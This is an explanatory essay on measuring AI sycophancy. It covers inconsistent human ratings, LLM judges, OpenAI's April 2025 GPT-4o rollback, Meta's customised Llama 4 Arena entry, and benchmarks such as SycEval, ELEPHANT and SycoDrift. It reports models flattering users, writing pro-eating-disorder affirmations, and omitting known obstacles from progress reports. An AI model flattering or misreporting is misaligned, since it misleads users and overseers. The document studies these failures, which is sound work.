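A benchmark can match ratings that measure very little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled opinion. Some responses were close to random, while others depended on how the question was worded.

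The researchers found similar behaviour in data used for training models. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also studied *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot would be, again out of 100. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases, but were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent.

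To measure each annotator's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variation in the annotator's ratings within each group by the variation expected among randomly chosen requests that the same person had rated. A ratio well below 1 meant that the annotator rated similar requests alike, and a ratio near 1 meant that the ratings varied about as much within a group as among random requests.

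The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. Random noise alone would not make the inconsistent ratings so clearly more lenient. A benchmark matched to the full set of ratings would inherit that leniency.

However, the ratio is a debatable measure of inconsistency, because two requests about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and an annotator who notices this will give more varied ratings. When the researchers simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 majority verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6 per cent therefore measures how much the verdicts depend on who is rating, and does not show that the consistent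 annotators were right.

It is also not an error rate for ratings of chatbot answers, because the annotators rated requests. *PluriHarms* lists this as a limitation, along with its use of English and US-based annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 per cent of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this would add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost. The repeated items could reveal annotators who answer almost at random, but not those who consistently use the wrong standard. The man with the guest list, for example, might give the flattering reply top marks both times.

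### Judges that agree with one another

Replacing people with automatic judges can make ratings more consistent without making them more valid. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) gives the extreme example of a judge that marks every answer as compliant with the rules. Its ratings are perfectly consistent, but it never finds a violation. The paper therefore measures validity separately, using 49 cases for which people had already recorded the expected answers.

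In a small study of legal reasoning, agreement among the language models used as raters was a poor indicator of their agreement with people. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three language models from different companies rated how comprehensive each step of the analysis was, using the court's own reasoning as a guide. Agreement beyond chance was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. The correlation between each model's ratings and the students' average ranged from 0.16 to 0.33.

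The students' ratings were more consistent than the 0.09 suggests. Most were near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, and 87 per cent were within a point of each other. But if 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one student, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of three at about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then correlate at only about 0.48 with that average, the square root of 0.23. Some of the apparent gap between models and people is therefore noise in the human ratings. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, but not on conciseness, where their agreement was 0.08, against 0.11 for the students.

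The same study includes something close to a criterion check on the human ratings. GPT-5.4 also predicted whether the court would find a violation, and the students rated its analyses almost equally comprehensive when the prediction was right (4.27) and when it was wrong (4.20). Raina and colleagues do not treat the court's decision as the standard for good reasoning, since a sound analysis can reach a different conclusion. Even so, the comprehensiveness ratings would have been almost no help in deciding which predictions to trust.

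Agreement between people and judges also varies with the behaviour they are assessing. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 models. Three automatic judges rated all of them on five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlation between human and judge ratings of the models was as follows:

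| Trait | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.18 to 0.84 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.06 to 0.86 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.82 |
| Deference | 0.25 | −0.21 to 0.59 |

Agreement was lowest on deference, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain. The human ratings of deference also had a reliability of only 0.31, although ratings of verbosity were equally unreliable and still correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings. Deference here means keeping to the task and withholding judgement, so the result does not measure how well judges detect flattery. It does suggest that a judge validated on one kind of behaviour may not be valid for another.

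Contreras also had the models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. Their answers were highly consistent but had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. For responsiveness, the correlation was 0.53 with the automatic judges' ratings and 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against the judges' ratings would have thought it fairly valid for that trait.

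Shared errors are especially worrying in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used automatic judges. In 13 of them, no human experts helped check the judge, and 27 used only judges from the GPT family. The review warns that a judge and a model with the same knowledge gaps can agree on a wrong answer because neither detects the mistake.

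Telling an LLM judge what to look for may not solve the problem either, because its overall verdict may not follow from its scores on the listed criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to test this. The criterion scores explained 74 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10 per cent in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B. A designer could add "harm to others" to the instructions of a judge like DeepSeek-R1-32B and get sensible scores for it, but find that the final verdict hardly changed.

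Huang and colleagues tried to validate their emotional support test without human ratings, because people agree so little about such conversations. Their evidence included agreement among judges from five model families and the test's ability to reproduce a known order of older and newer models. But judges from different families can still share errors, and the researchers accept that their checks do not replace a trial in which people use the same scoring guide.

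### The objection from paternalism

Using an independent criterion can mean overruling the model's users, which may seem paternalistic. The man with the guest list is an adult who knows his friend better than any expert does. He may want comfort more than advice, and he is free to end a friendship for a bad reason. A designer who labels his preferred answer harmful may be replacing his values with her own.

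The results from Ghafouri and colleagues lend this objection some support. In their data, removing inconsistent annotators, which looks like a technical correction, also removed many of the more lenient ones and so made the standard of harm stricter. *PluriHarms* found that judgements of harm depend on who makes them as well as on the request, so there may be no neutral panel to decide what counts as harmful.

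One reply is that a benchmark can measure harm without overruling anyone. If designers publish separate scores for approval and harm, users can still choose a model that pleases them. The objection is stronger once a developer trains a model to lower its harm score, because users may then no longer get the answers they preferred.

Often, though, the independent criterion serves the user's own purpose. The woman with the positive test wants to know how likely she is to be ill, so marking down an answer that misled her respects that aim, even if she would have rated it highly. This argument is weaker for the man, who might value his friendship less than a therapist would.

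Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A test that penalises the reply because it harms the user's friend is not paternalistic, since the penalty is there to protect her. The user's right to make his own decisions does not include deciding how much her reputation matters.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest in reply that some ratings may not express a settled preference. They give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. But experts don't automatically have the right to decide just because users' ratings are unstable, since experts can also be inconsistent or bring values that users don't share.

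The objection is most convincing when an answer has no factual errors, affects only the user, and is one the user would still want after thinking it over. The user's approval is then probably the best available measure of the answer's quality, and a test that scored the answer as harmful would have its own validity problem.

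## Two failures in April 2025: the GPT-4o update and Llama 4

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

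Also in April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, while the version Meta released publicly ranked far lower. In both the Llama 4 and GPT-4o cases, a model did well because people liked its answers, but only the GPT-4o case includes evidence of harmful advice.

### How OpenAI changed the training

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward signal.

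OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a flattering answer gets −1 from the primary signal and +1 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the total is −0.6 and training discourages flattery. If the primary signal's weight falls to 40 per cent, the total is +0.2 and training encourages flattery, even though both signals still give the answer the same scores.

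OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback may have been only part of the cause. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed, since OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that adding a user profile to the prompt increased inappropriate agreement, which makes a role for memory more plausible.

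### Four reviews before release

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways, including an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results.

| Review | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked with it | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
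| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect the fault because none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this research part of its release process.

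OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on people who try to misuse a model. Sycophancy can occur without a malicious user, and it may harm the person asking for advice. OpenAI also measured hallucination (inventing false information) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

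The A/B test measured approval, which sycophancy tends to raise. Its reliance on averages was a further weakness. Suppose a new version wins 60 per cent of comparisons with the old one in 95 out of 100 conversations. In the other five it encourages something dangerous, and users dislike this so much that it wins only 20 per cent. Its overall share is then

0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 58%,

so it still looks like an improvement. If users had enjoyed the encouragement as much as the other answers, its share would have been 60 per cent. A difference of two points would be easy to miss in a small test, even though the users in this example recognised the bad answers.

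OpenAI then had to weigh the good scores against a few testers' unease. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

### The withdrawal

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and other signals, including user feedback, over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

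User feedback therefore helped to expose the fault, although favourable user feedback had led OpenAI to release the update. OpenAI does not explain why the feedback changed. One possible reason is that the A/B test involved only a small number of users, while ChatGPT had about 500 million a week. Another is that people who complain about a chatbot's manner are usually thinking of many answers, whereas a thumbs up concerns one. The flattery was also blatant, and people might have taken much longer to notice subtler flattery.

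### What the GPT-4o case proves

The GPT-4o update shows that a harmful change in behaviour can pass a review that includes offline tests, expert testing and measures of user approval. It also shows that approval can outweigh a correct warning, which OpenAI had before the release.

The GPT-4o failure does not show which weakness in OpenAI's review was decisive. One was that no release test measured sycophancy. Another was that the A/B test misleadingly counted users' approval as success. These have different remedies. If OpenAI had added more requests for personal advice to its tests but scored the answers by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update would probably have looked even better. A test that scored sycophancy as a fault might have caught the problem, but OpenAI would still have had to give that result more weight than users' enthusiasm.

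The GPT-4o update is only indirect evidence about benchmarks built to match ratings. OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness to users, but does not say whether it chose them for their agreement with human ratings. The A/B test consisted of the ratings themselves, so a benchmark that accurately predicted its result would also have supported the release.

The evidence of harm is also limited. OpenAI gives no figures for how much sycophancy increased or how many people acted on bad advice. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from October 2026 that linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Some of the cases also involved other AI models, and the links do not show that a chatbot caused any of the deaths. The investigation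 associated the cases with GPT-4o in general, and the April update was in use for only a few days.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In its announcement of Llama 4, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena (quoted in Willison, 2025). The score is a model's Bradley-Terry strength on a larger scale, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher.

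People who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental version on the leaderboard. Arena, then called LMArena, responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons between the experimental version and other models, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental version's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

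Arena said, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

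Arena added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its policies to prevent the same confusion. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version finished below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The often-repeated figure of 32nd place comes from a user's 11 April post, which the article reproduces. Arena gave no rank in its statement because it planned to publish the result later.

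### Style and harm are different findings

The two versions of Maverick ranked about 30 places apart, but this gap does not measure the effect of style. Meta may have changed more than the model's style, and a small difference in score can span many places when models have similar scores. Arena's later analysis of tone gives a rough idea of how much style might contribute. The advantage it found for very positive answers over neutral ones is equivalent to a lead of about 100 points, though differences in quality may explain part of it.

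None of this shows that the experimental version gave worse advice than the public one. Its answers may have been equally accurate, and voters may have preferred its manner. The votes alone cannot show whether this was the case, but researchers could investigate by checking the published answers against facts or expert judgement.

The leaderboard also worked as intended, because it recorded which answers voters preferred. The mistake was to treat the experimental version's score as evidence about the public version. Arena's new policies address that mistake, whether or not voters judge quality well. But they do nothing about a model whose public version pleases voters with bad answers, and style control would not help if those answers pleased voters by taking the user's side.

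### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than an immediate thumbs up, since some people discover later that advice was bad. But it is still a form of approval, and a man who drops a friend from his guest list could stay satisfied indefinitely if he never learns how the friend felt.

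In its longer account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI made promises that depend less on approval. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. Under that policy, a poor result on a rough measure or the judgement of testers could block a release even if the A/B test looked good. The testers' unease could therefore have stopped the April update.

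The company also promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It promised to announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations.

### What the developers report now

Digital Trends reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, released later in 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Wizwand, a second-hand source that collects benchmark results, lists scores from an offline test in its *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4o scored 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (64 per cent lower) and 4 for its reasoning version (72 per cent lower).

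Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists reductions in sycophancy of 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. If these figures are accurate, OpenAI had begun to use A/B tests to measure how often a model was sycophantic as well as whether people liked it. The April 2025 test could have measured both too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September, has no separate heading for sycophancy in its sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. Several tests in those sections cover related behaviour by a standard other than users' approval. For example, OpenAI tests whether the model encourages emotional reliance in users under 18, and scores the answers by its own rules for teenagers. Astra did better on those tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The tests include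 difficult cases drawn from real use, so the scores do not indicate how often the problem occurs in ordinary conversations.

The card also has the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". If those cases are errors that users reported, the test may help detect faults that people notice, but it would contain few of the errors they approve of.

The November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 includes a finding closer to the second kind. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A user who sees only a positive progress report may well approve of it. OpenAI could detect the omission because it knew about the obstacle.

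OpenAI has published less about an update that it presented as a reduction in flattery. On 29 October 2026, it gave users of ChatGPT's free version a new edition of GPT-6 Luna that writes shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the announcement contained no comparative results for flattery. The accompanying safety report did contain results for other qualities, all of them slightly worse than for the edition of 7 October:

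| Test | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions, adjusted for length) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new edition also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The reduction in flattery may not have caused the extra errors, because the answers also became about 12 per cent shorter and OpenAI may have made other changes.

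Anthropic has also reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to wphillipmoore's research note *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). The scores came from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing how models behave. A relative reduction does not show how common the behaviour remains. A fall of 75 per cent could be from 40 sycophantic answers in 100 to 10, or from 4 to 1.

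Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a qualification about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase suggests answers that are more discouraging than the situation warrants, which could score well on a test that measures only flattery. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on user wellbeing as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5.

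Some outside research supports the developers' claims. According to Digital Trends, a study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

A Stanford study, by contrast, found that language models had become more likely to agree with users. Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that the researchers followed known weaknesses of the models over several years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but this tendency and two other weaknesses had become worse. The study may be compatible with OpenAI's findings, because OpenAI's main comparison starts from GPT-4o, an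 unusually sycophantic model. Sycophancy could have fallen a lot since then and still be more common than it was in earlier models.

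## Tests that target sycophancy directly

A test for sycophancy needs a standard other than the user's approval, because sycophantic answers tend to win it. Researchers have used four such standards: a known correct answer, the model's own answer to a neutral question, the judgment of people outside the conversation, and a label for whether the user's claim deserves support.

### Giving up a correct answer

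*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user objects. The model answers a question, and an automatic judge marks the answer right or wrong. A scripted user then objects, pushing the model towards a wrong answer if it was right and towards the correct one if it was wrong. The objection comes in four strengths: a plain denial, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation. The judge then marks the model's new answer. The paper calls a change from right to wrong regressive sycophancy and a change from wrong to right progressive sycophancy.

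In SycEval, the models changed their answers in 58.19 per cent of cases, 43.52 per cent towards the truth and 14.66 per cent away from it. About three quarters of the changes therefore produced a correct answer. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise SycEval for counting every change as sycophancy, since a model that accepts a justified correction has done nothing wrong.

The harmful part of the total is also hard to compare between models, because it is a share of all cases and depends on how many answers were initially right. Suppose two models each give in to half of all objections. One initially answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, so it abandons 20 correct answers and fixes 30 wrong ones. The other initially answers 80 correctly, so it abandons 40 and fixes 10. The more accurate model appears twice as sycophantic in the harmful direction, although both abandon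 half of their correct answers.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating separate acceptance rates for wrong and correct answers. When a user proposed a specific answer, the small model Qwen2.5-3B accepted 43.5 per cent of wrong proposals and 77.8 per cent of correct ones. Qwen3-4B was much better at resisting errors but more reluctant to accept corrections. It accepted 1.0 per cent of wrong proposals and 42.4 per cent of correct ones.

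A larger medical test, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), has 1.2 million trials, each built around a verified answer and a false claim that physicians had checked. In its longer conversations, the model answers before the user makes the false claim, and the researchers keep only trials in which that answer was correct, so a model that then adopts the claim has abandoned a correct answer. In the single-message trials, the claim arrives with the question, and an answer that matches it counts as sycophancy. Some of those answers may be ordinary mistakes, unless the researchers had also given the model the verified answer.

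### Two confounds in SycEval

SycEval also compares objections users make after the model answers with claims they make before it answers. In mathematics, sycophancy was higher when the claim came first (61.75 per cent against 56.52 per cent), a difference Fanous and colleagues attributed to timing.

Gupta and colleagues found that the wording differed as well. A user who makes a claim in advance has to name an answer, such as "the answer is C". In the two weakest objections afterwards, the user only tells the model that it is wrong. To separate the effects of timing and wording, the researchers wrote a version in which the user objects afterwards and names an answer. The figures below are changes, in percentage points, in how often the model adopted the answer the user had in mind.

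| Model and question format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of making the claim first, when both versions name an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer increased sycophancy every time. When both versions named an answer, timing had the opposite effect from the published result in three of the five comparisons. In the free-answer test of Llama 3.1 8B, naming an answer added almost 50 points at the two lowest strengths. It added only a few points at the two highest, where SycEval's own wording already names an answer.

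The other confound was an instruction about the format of the reply, which many tests include so that a program can read the answer. SycEval puts this instruction in the user's objection. On 36 multiple-choice questions, moving such an instruction to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The placement of a formatting instruction could therefore change which model looks more sycophantic.

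The audit covers three small open models, so it doesn't show how much these details affected the commercial models in the original study. It also doesn't cast doubt on the behaviour itself, since the models gave in to objections of every strength.

### Giving different people different verdicts

Many requests for advice have no answer key, but a tester can still check whether a model's opinion depends on what the user wants to hear. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Contrastive Anchor Probing (CAP). It uses 600 everyday topics on which either view is defensible, 50 in each of 12 areas such as diet, money and relationships.

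CAP first asks a model 30 times, in neutral terms, whether something is good or bad. If at least 80 per cent of the answers agree, the majority view becomes the model's "anchor". In a new conversation, the user expresses a preference for the opposite view, without giving a reason, and asks the same question. CAP also repeats this 30 times. An answer that matches the user's preference counts as sycophantic.

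Of 10,200 combinations of model and topic, 9,682 had a firm enough anchor, and these produced 290,460 answers from 17 models. Reversal rates ranged from 5.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7 per cent for Mistral 7B, an older and much smaller model. All eight closed models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, had rates of 17.5 per cent or lower.

On some topics, a reversal may be a reasonable response to the user's preference, although Jiang and colleagues argue that it can only be sycophancy because the user has supplied no relevant information. If someone asks whether studying in a café is a good idea and mentions that she would like to try it, her preference is a reason in favour. The results fit this objection, since models reversed 39 per cent of their answers about education and 32 per cent of those about relationships, but only 7 per cent of those about the environment. Jiang and colleagues themselves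 suspect that models reverse more often when a choice seems to be the user's own business.

Among the 12 models with a score on Arena's leaderboard, those with higher scores reversed much less often, so a ranking based on votes can contain some information about sycophancy. However, the researchers used the leaderboard score as a measure of general capability, and the correlation may disappear among equally capable models, which a developer would find hardest to choose between.

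Reversals are also hard to recognise from a single answer. Given a sycophantic answer and a non-sycophantic one, the best of 14 automatic detectors would have identified the sycophantic one about 70 per cent of the time on average. Two small language models acting as judges would have done so 59 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers had removed some obvious clues by telling the models that wrote the answers not to open by mentioning the user's preference. But a judge in a benchmark such as Arena-Hard-Auto has a similar difficulty, because it never sees what the same model would have told someone else.

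The same idea works for quarrels, where a tester can present the case from each side. Suppose that the man with the guest list describes what happened and asks a chatbot whether he was in the wrong. In a separate conversation, his friend describes the same events and asks whether she was. Outsiders who know the whole story would blame him and clear her. Four invented models give these verdicts:

| Model | Verdict on the man | Verdict on his friend | Consistency test | Verdicts that match the outsiders' |
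|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not in the wrong | Not in the wrong | Fails | 1 of 2 |
| B | In the wrong | Not in the wrong | Passes | 2 of 2 |
| C | Not in the wrong | In the wrong | Passes | 0 of 2 |
| D | In the wrong | In the wrong | Passes | 1 of 2 |

Model A fails the test because it sides with whoever is asking. Model C passes although it blames the wrong person, and model D passes by blaming everybody. Only the last column shows that B is the best of the four, and filling in that column requires a judgement about who was right.

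Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 11 models in *ELEPHANT*. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's side. On average, the models cleared both people in 48 per cent of the pairs. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because rewriting a story can make the wrongdoer's fault harder to see.

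The researchers' scoring rule counts only pairs in which both people are cleared, so a model like D, or one that gave no verdicts, would get a perfect score. One copy of Llama 3 8B, which they had trained to be less sycophantic, scored a perfect 0.00 but failed to give a usable verdict on most prompts.

### Verdicts from people outside the conversation

The rest of ELEPHANT compares models with people. Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as preserving the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image that people want others to accept. A GPT-4o grader checks each answer for three behaviours: validating the user's feelings or perspective, being indirect where clear guidance was possible, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. The score for each behaviour is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies to the same prompts, so zero means that the model does it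 as often as people do.

On the 3,027 requests for personal advice that the *Science* study also used, the average rates were:

| Behaviour | Models | People | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 0.63 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% | 0.28 |

These gaps do not show that people's replies were better, because a stranger on a forum may be more abrupt than a good adviser would be. The researchers therefore ran the same test on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, where affirmation is harder to defend. Models were still 46 points above people on average. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which validated these users about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often.

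An earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), used the forum's verdicts more directly. In one post, a visitor to a park without bins had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The forum blamed the visitor, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The eight models cleared between 18 and 65 per cent of the posters the forum had blamed, with an average of 42 per cent.

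This test scores a model on how well it matches a set of human ratings. It can still detect flattery because the raters were not the people being flattered. If the man with the guest list had posted his story on the forum, its readers would have had no reason to spare his feelings, and a chatbot that told him he was right would have disagreed with their verdict.

Having no stake in the disputes only partly explains why forum readers' ratings can expose flattery. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study had no stake either, but they missed many of the endorsements. They were judging the chatbot's answers, which were warm and well written. Forum readers judge what the poster did and never see the chatbot's answer, so its wording cannot influence them. A benchmark designer could collect similar ratings by asking outsiders about the situation before anyone has answered it.

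### When the crowd is wrong

The forum's readers hear only the poster's side of each story, so their verdict is more convincing when they blame the poster than when they clear the poster. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the verdicts reflect Western and American norms. The earlier version took the top comment as the crowd's verdict, although readers may have been closely split.

Errors in the Reddit forum's verdicts matter more as models improve. Suppose the forum blames 1,000 posters and is wrong about 100 of them. A flattering model that clears 420 will look bad whatever the correct verdicts are. But a model that judges every case correctly will clear the 100 innocent posters and seem sycophantic 10 per cent of the time, while a model that copies the forum will score zero. The test can separate flatterers from the rest, but among good models it would rank those that copy the forum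 above those that judge correctly.

Presenting both sides of a quarrel avoids some of this dependence, since a model that clears both people is inconsistent whichever of them was right. The forum still influences the test, because Cheng and colleagues selected posts on which it had reached a clear verdict. They then used an automatic judge to keep only cases where the other person was clearly at fault. Without that step, the test would penalise models for correctly saying that neither person had done anything wrong.

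Another set of 3,777 statements had no human replies for comparison. Each statement contained an unsupported assumption, such as that the writer's partner does not love them. The researchers assumed that accepting half of these assumptions would be normal. Models accepted 86 per cent, so they scored 0.36, the amount above that rate. If the right rate is zero, the score would be 0.86. The researchers let the reader choose which rate to use.

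### Deciding in advance whether the user is right

Most of ELEPHANT's scores count validation whether or not the user deserved it. SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test prompts by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, addresses this by labelling the user's claim in every prompt before any model answers. The claim may be false, contested, or impossible for anyone else to check, and in the last case the label also records whether it seems grounded or distorted. The prompts cover facts, morals, the user's view of themselves, the user's work and the nature of AI. They vary in how much is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement.

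The grader described earlier, which rates how far an answer challenges or validates the user, combines its rating with this label. An answer fails if it does not challenge a claim that needed correction. If the man says that his friend is unreliable because she cancelled once for a sick child, the answer "you're right to feel that way about her" fails. Attacking a valid claim is also a mistake, but it does not count towards this score.

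The personalization experiment described earlier depended on this distinction. The 7-point rise in inappropriate agreement after the model saw a user's profile could not simply reflect warmer answers to people who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a rise when the model first saw a conversation with a different user, but a small fall when it first saw a long analytical text. The model may therefore be responding to the social setting as well as to what it knows about the user.

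SycoDrift is less informative about which kinds of pressure cause the problem. Each prompt is meant to use one of seven tactics, such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. In SycoDrift's own check of 210 prompts, two other automatic judges both detected the intended tactic in 75.7 per cent, but both judged it to be the main tactic in only 23.3 per cent. A higher failure rate on the "flattery" prompts could therefore be due to something else in those prompts.

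The labels also mean that whoever writes them, rather than the grader, has to make the difficult judgement. If a label wrongly calls a user's complaint unfounded, a model that sensibly agrees with her will fail the test. This risk is small when the label concerns a date or a sum, and much larger when it concerns a quarrel between friends.

FIGS separates agreement from kindness by scoring each conversation twice. The first score measures whether the model's judgements follow the evidence, including whether it changes them for a good reason. The second measures whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and lets the user make their own decisions. A reply that told the man only that a child's fever is a good excuse would do well on the first score and poorly on the second, because it ignores his disappointment.

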